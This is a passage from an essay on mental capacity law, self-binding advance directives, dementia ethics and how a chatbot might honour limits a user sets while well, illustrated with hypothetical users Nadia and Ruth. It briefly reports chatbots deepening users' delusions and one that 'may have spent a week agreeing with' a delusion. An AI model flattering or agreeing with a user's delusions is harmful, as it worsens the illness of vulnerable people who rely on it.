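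An earlier judge had found that her capacity fluctuated. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Fluctuating capacity*, he held that she had capacity when she made appropriate decisions and lacked it when she made "manifestly inappropriate" ones. This comes close to letting her decide only when she agreed with her doctors, although the Act protects unwise choices. It also tests only her refusals, but a psychologist told Newton that when she accepted treatment, she was probably being dependent and not showing that she understood the risk.

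Newton avoided the problem by treating diet, blood tests, insulin and hospital admission as one "macro-decision" about managing diabetes. He reasoned that whether a diabetic should eat a carrot, for example, depends on what they have already eaten and will eat later. He found that the woman in the case couldn't make the macro-decision. He accepted that she could sometimes make the smaller ones, but held that on this approach "the issue of fluctuating capacity simply does not arise". Her lawyers objected that people who can make many of the smaller decisions would lose the right to make any. They proposed separate groups of decisions, such as diet, testing and life-saving treatment. Newton found this logically attractive but wrong for her.

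*Cheshire West v PWK*, also from 2019, concerned a young man who could often reason well when relaxed but not when anxious. Sir Mark Hedley distinguished isolated decisions, such as making a will, from decisions that arise repeatedly and at short notice, such as managing money. For repeated decisions he took a "longitudinal view", judging the person's ability over a long period rather than at a single moment. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Fluctuating capacity – another judicial take* reports that, on this view, the man lacked capacity for every decision in dispute, including those about the internet, social media and the use of his own car.

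Naming a trusted contact is an isolated decision, so Ruth needs capacity only when she does it. Using a chatbot every day is a repeated decision. A court that assessed her capacity over time, known as the longitudinal view, might find that she lacks capacity for all of it, even if she is lucid most mornings. Legally, that would be like leaving oversight switched on all the time. Hedley tried to soften this approach by requiring that a person's views carry more weight the closer they are to having capacity at that moment, and that nobody make a decision that can't later be changed. Both requirements depend on an overseer who keeps paying attention.

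### Orders that apply only in a crisis

Judges sometimes use a narrower method, an anticipatory declaration, which says in advance what carers may do if a person loses capacity. The first clear example is *Wakefield v DN* (2019). DN, an autistic man, could decide about his home and care except during what everyone involved called meltdowns. The order, which Lieven (2023), in *A Local Authority v PG & Ors*, reproduces, let staff follow an agreed plan during a meltdown, using the least force necessary. It left him in charge the rest of the time. Henke (2025), in *Darlington Borough Council v AW & Ors*, reviews the later cases:

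| Case | How the loss of capacity appeared | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| *Wakefield v DN* (2019) | In meltdowns with known triggers | Made an order for meltdowns only |
| *A Local Authority v PG* (2023) | With anxiety, at home and outside, sometimes mixed with drinking | Found that she lacked capacity about care and contact throughout |
| *Leicestershire v P* (2024) | When she dissociated, which was rare and hard to recognise | Refused an order; carers could rely on the Act and a crisis plan |
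| *Oldham v KZ* (2024) | In episodes that were clear to his carers | Made an anticipatory order |
| *Darlington v AW* (2025) | In crises whose circumstances the evidence did not define clearly enough | Refused an order and found that she had capacity |

The courts made these orders when the people present could recognise the change. In PG's case, Lieven thought that two care workers might reach different conclusions depending on how much of an incident each had seen. AW was 18 and had harmed herself many times, and her psychiatrist had written that her bad periods were predictable. After he gave evidence, all the parties agreed that the periods were not clear enough to base an order on. If a psychiatrist can't define the trigger after interviewing someone three times, a company shouldn't expect its software to find one in her chats.

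Carers without an order still have the Act's general protection if their belief that a person lacks capacity is reasonable. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Anticipating the reasonableness of responses* describes this standard as "we do not expect perfection, but a coherent explanation". The protection probably does not extend to a chatbot company, but the company could at least meet the same standard by showing the user why a limit now applies.

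Good behaviour under supervision can also give a misleading picture of capacity. Cobb (2025), in *Calderdale Metropolitan Borough Council v LS & Anor*, returned to the case of a woman with a mild intellectual disability. In June 2023 he had found that she could decide about the internet, her care and her contacts. Staff lifted their restrictions, and that summer she put herself at serious risk and could focus on little except her online activity. In 2025 her lawyers proposed treating her as having capacity to decide about her home and care as long as compulsory support stayed in place. Cobb refused, because a person who can decide only inside a framework that others impose isn't deciding for herself. He found that she lacked capacity to decide about the internet but asked for her support plan to take account of the decorating and holiday websites she enjoys.

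Unlike Stitch, the woman in *Leicestershire v P* asked for the framework herself. She wanted carers to follow her if she left the house in a crisis and to stop her from disabling the internet. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Anticipatory declarations and supporting P in her wish to protect herself* interprets the judgment as endorsing a document in which she sets out those wishes, and suggests similar documents for people with bipolar disorder.

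### Binding oneself in advance

An advance choice is an instruction that a person gives while they have capacity, to apply when they lack it. A psychiatric advance directive gives such instructions for mental health care, such as naming a drug that helped last time and a hospital to avoid. In a self-binding directive, the person also consents in advance to compulsory treatment and tells clinicians to overrule any later refusal. Some people call this a Ulysses contract, after the Greek hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them.

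For Nadia, an advance choice has a large advantage over a standing overseer, because she decides what counts as trouble and her sister has no role until trouble starts. Many people with her condition also seem to want this. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey sent to the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. Of 932 people who reported a diagnosis, 719 (77%) thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 120 (13%) were neutral and 90 (10%) were against. The researchers then studied the written reasons given by 565 of them. Of the 463 in this group who were in favour, 89% said their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell.

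Of those who gave reasons in favour of the idea, 36% had been detained under mental health law, compared with 25% of those who gave reasons against, so experience of coercion does not seem to have turned people against it. But 26 of the 65 opponents said that their thinking during an episode was valid, and a design that assumes otherwise would wrong them.

These figures probably overstate support. Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, and those who did were mostly white, female and well educated. The question began with the words "some people think" such a statement is a good idea. It was also about the idea in general, and a person can approve of self-binding statements without wanting to sign one.

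Few people with bipolar disorder make formal advance statements about their treatment. In two surveys covered by the review *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar*, about 11% and 17% of people with the disorder had made a statement requesting particular treatment, and about 10% and 6% had made one refusing it. The review also describes a study in which all the participants with bipolar disorder chose to write instructions rather than name someone to decide for them.

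The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008, but very few people use them. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven people with a directive, 13 professionals and a policy expert. One patient valued her directive because she never became dangerous enough for doctors to admit her under the ordinary rules. A psychologist thought early medication had greatly shortened another patient's stay. The interviewees also described instructions that nobody could carry out, documents that staff couldn't find in a crisis, and uncertainty about when a directive should take effect. The study recruited patients through their clinicians, so it may have missed people whose directives had gone badly.

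No one seems to have run a randomised trial of self-binding directives. Trials of milder plans, which record preferences without authorising force, have had mixed results. In England, Claire Henderson and colleagues randomised 160 people with severe mental illness and reported in 2004 that 13% of those with a joint crisis plan had a compulsory admission within 15 months, compared with 27% of those without one. Graham Thornicroft and colleagues repeated the test with 569 people and in 2013 reported rates of 18% with a plan and 20% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. In France, Aurélie Tinland and colleagues tested having people write directives with help from peer workers who had experienced mental illness themselves. Their 2022 trial of 394 people found compulsory admission rates of 27% with that help and 40% without it.

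The English teams in the larger trial often didn't carry out the planning properly, which may explain much of the gap between its results and those of the other two. If so, a blank form in a settings menu will achieve little, and Nadia would need someone to go through it with her.

### Whose wishes count in dementia

When Nadia recovers, she can read what she wrote in March and say whether she is glad that people followed it. Ruth will not return to the state of mind in which she wrote her instructions. Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about whether instructions like hers should still bind the person who wrote them.

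Ronald Dworkin set out one side in *Life's Dominion* (1993), using the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had visited and described. She seemed to read her mystery novels at random and painted the same shapes every day, and the student thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin imagined that years earlier Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she might get after developing dementia, and that she now had pneumonia.

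Dworkin argued that people have two kinds of interests. Experiential interests are interests in having pleasant experiences, and Margo still has those. Critical interests are interests in living the kind of life one thinks is good, and they are why people care about raising their children well or dying with dignity. He thought autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by such convictions. Margo can no longer do this, so in his view her autonomy lies in the decisions she made when she could, which he called precedent autonomy. He admitted that letting a happy woman die might seem unforgivable, but held that saving her would violate her autonomy.

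Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people don't live by a plan for their whole life. People who sign advance directives often know little about what living with dementia is like. A competent patient can change her mind if the illness turns out to be more bearable than she feared, but Margo can no longer reconsider. Dresser also doubted whether the woman who signed and the woman with pneumonia are clearly the same person in the sense that would give one authority over the other. She wanted doctors to focus on the patient as she is now.

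Agnieszka Jaworska accepted neither position entirely. *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) argues that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things long after they have lost track of their life as a whole. A person who values her friendships, rather than just wanting them, thinks she would be making a mistake if she stopped caring about them, and her self-respect depends partly on living up to that value. Jaworska describes Dr B, a retired scientist with dementia who took great pride in helping with a research project and dismissed the games at his day centre as filler. He needed other people to arrange the work, but the value he placed on it was his own, and Jaworska thinks it should count in decisions about him now.

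Suppose Ruth wrote at 70, "Never leave me with a machine for company." At 80 she talks to her chatbot every evening and likes it. Dworkin's argument favours taking the chatbot away, and Dresser's favours letting her keep it. Jaworska would ask what the conversations mean to her. If Ruth says she is teaching the chatbot bookkeeping because she thinks somebody should know how to do it properly, she is still acting on a value.

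The old sentence seems a weak reason to remove a harmless pleasure, partly because Ruth was picturing something she had never tried. "If I start sending money to strangers, stop me" would have had more force, because she would have known what it meant and fraud serves neither her old values nor her present ones. English law doesn't wholly favour either her earlier or her present wishes. Anyone deciding for her must consider both, particularly her earlier written statements. Even an advance refusal of medical treatment, which can be legally binding, can be challenged if she later behaves inconsistently with it. Kitzinger (2025) lists this among the usual grounds of dispute, together with doubts about whether the person had capacity when she signed and whether somebody forged the document or pressured her.

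### Advance statements for a chatbot

In *Delusions by Design?* (2025), the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues proposed adapting advance statements for AI, in response to reports of people whose delusions had grown during long conversations with chatbots. A person prone to psychosis would write personal instructions for the chatbot while well, ideally with a clinician. These might describe the themes of earlier episodes and the first signs of a relapse. A digital advance statement would add what the person wants the chatbot to do if those signs return, such as stop exploring a theme or suggest calling someone.

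The proposal is sensible because a man who has twice believed that his neighbours were broadcasting his thoughts can describe his warning signs far better than a general detector can predict them. But it did not include a trial. Instructions kept in an ordinary settings box are easy to delete, and the chatbot meant to notice a delusion may have spent a week agreeing with it. The company should therefore run the check separately from the conversation and, where possible, store the signs without the diagnosis, since a description of the user can make a model's answers worse.

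*Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (Chang, Reig and colleagues, 2025) offers the nearest evidence on memory loss. The researchers showed storyboards to 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy and to nine pairs, each with an older adult who had memory problems and a caregiver. In one story, an AI agent tells a woman's son about her driving mistakes. In another, an agent locks the front door when a man with a history of wandering tries to leave, and messages his wife.

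The healthy participants wanted an agent that stayed in the background and followed instructions. Many resisted having one yet, and some worried that accepting help would bring on decline. Participants with memory problems were more willing to let it step in. A 69-year-old man said that if he often made mistakes with money, "my children need to know". A 70-year-old woman wanted to write the agent into her legal papers while she could still decide, so that it could speak for her later. Others feared that it would "rat you out" about driving.

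Caregivers wanted control over the agent because they felt responsible for what happened. Other people hoped the agent would defend them if relatives ignored their preferences. An agent can't reliably serve both, and an older adult should know from the start whose instructions it follows in a disagreement.

Chang and colleagues conclude that the desire for control shifts as health declines, but their study compared different people at one time and didn't follow anyone through a decline. The two groups also overlapped. Seven of the 16 "healthy" participants reported memory problems on the questionnaire, and only one person in the other group had a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment. Caregivers took part when the people with memory problems gave their opinions, which may have hidden some disagreement. Five of the nine caregivers reported memory problems of their own, so a plan that hands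 control to a spouse also needs to cover what happens when the spouse declines. No one in the study used a working agent, and someone who approves of a locked door in a drawing may feel differently about having their own door locked.

### Nadia's rules, step by step

No chatbot company appears to offer a complete advance choice of this kind. A reasonable version for Nadia, whose chatbot can also make purchases, would have five stages.

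1. **March, when she is well.** Nadia and her nurse look back at her two episodes. She picks three warning signs: chatting between 1 and 5 a.m. on three nights in a week, trying to spend more than $500 in a day, and saying that she no longer needs sleep. If two of them appear, purchases over $200 will wait 48 hours, and the chat will close from 1 to 6 a.m. except for urgent help. Her sister will get a message that Nadia has written herself. The chatbot shows her a sample of each, and a week later it asks her to confirm the plan when she is alone.
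2. **June, when hypomania begins.** Hypomania is a milder form of mania. After the third late night, the chatbot tells Nadia what it has counted and shows her the note from March, but limits nothing. Two days later she orders $900 of camera equipment. That is the second sign, so the chatbot holds the order, tells her why and sends the message to her sister.
3. **The attempted override.** Nadia writes that she has never felt better and that she was timid in March. She cancels the plan and removes her sister. Both changes take effect after 48 hours if she confirms them then. If she writes that she is afraid of her sister, the company stops all messages to her at once.
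4. **Recovery.** If Nadia doesn't confirm, the limits stay until 14 days have passed without a new sign. They then end by themselves, and she doesn't have to prove to anyone that she is well.
5. **Review.** A month later she sees a record of what the chatbot counted, what it held and what her sister received. She may raise the spending limit, drop the night closure or delete the whole plan. If she does nothing for a year, it expires.

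The override is the most disputable part. People with hypomania often still have capacity, and nobody has assessed Nadia's. Gergel and colleagues identify this as the main worry about self-binding, since early intervention is useful because it comes before a person has clearly lost capacity. A company has no authority to hold her to the March plan for six weeks against her present will. A delay she chose herself is easier to defend. Several British banks let any customer block gambling payments, with a wait of often 48 hours or more before the block comes off, and they don't ask about a diagnosis or assess capacity. If Nadia needs a longer restriction, a clinician or someone else with legal authority has to see her.

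The rules also need to say what evidence counts:

| | What should count | What should not |
|---|---|---|
| To start the limits | Two different signs that Nadia chose, on separate days | Her diagnosis, an excited tone or an unusual opinion |
| To suspend them | A new time zone, a night shift or a purchase she listed in advance | A statement that she feels fine |
| To end them | A confirmed override, 14 days without a sign, or the expiry date | Her sister's permission |

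Requiring two signs prevents most false alarms. If each sign appeared by chance in one out of 20 weeks when the person was well, acting on either sign would cause about five false alarms a year, while requiring both would cause about one every eight years. False alarms under the two-sign rule would be more frequent in practice, because a work deadline can cause both late nights and a large order for equipment.

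Stitch's case shows a risk in the fourth stage. Because the chat closes at night, two weeks without night chats might mean only that the limit blocked Nadia from chatting. The company should also count her attempts to open the chat. It shouldn't extend the limits beyond six weeks because of those attempts without human review, since someone who checks a locked app at night may just be awake.

The design fails if Nadia opens another company's chatbot or uses her credit card directly, either of which takes a minute. In severe mania, she may wait out the 48 hours and confirm. The signs describe only her highs, so the design could miss a depression. Someone having a first episode has no history on which to base a plan. A controlling partner could dictate the plan, and the question a week later will reveal this only if the user feels safe enough to answer honestly.

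It would also need a different expiry rule for Ruth. An expiry date protects Nadia from a plan she has outgrown, but Ruth may be unable to renew the instruction to stop payments to strangers, and it could lapse when she needs it most. In her case, the date should prompt a visit from someone outside the family, who can ask what she wants now and read what she wanted when the plan was made.
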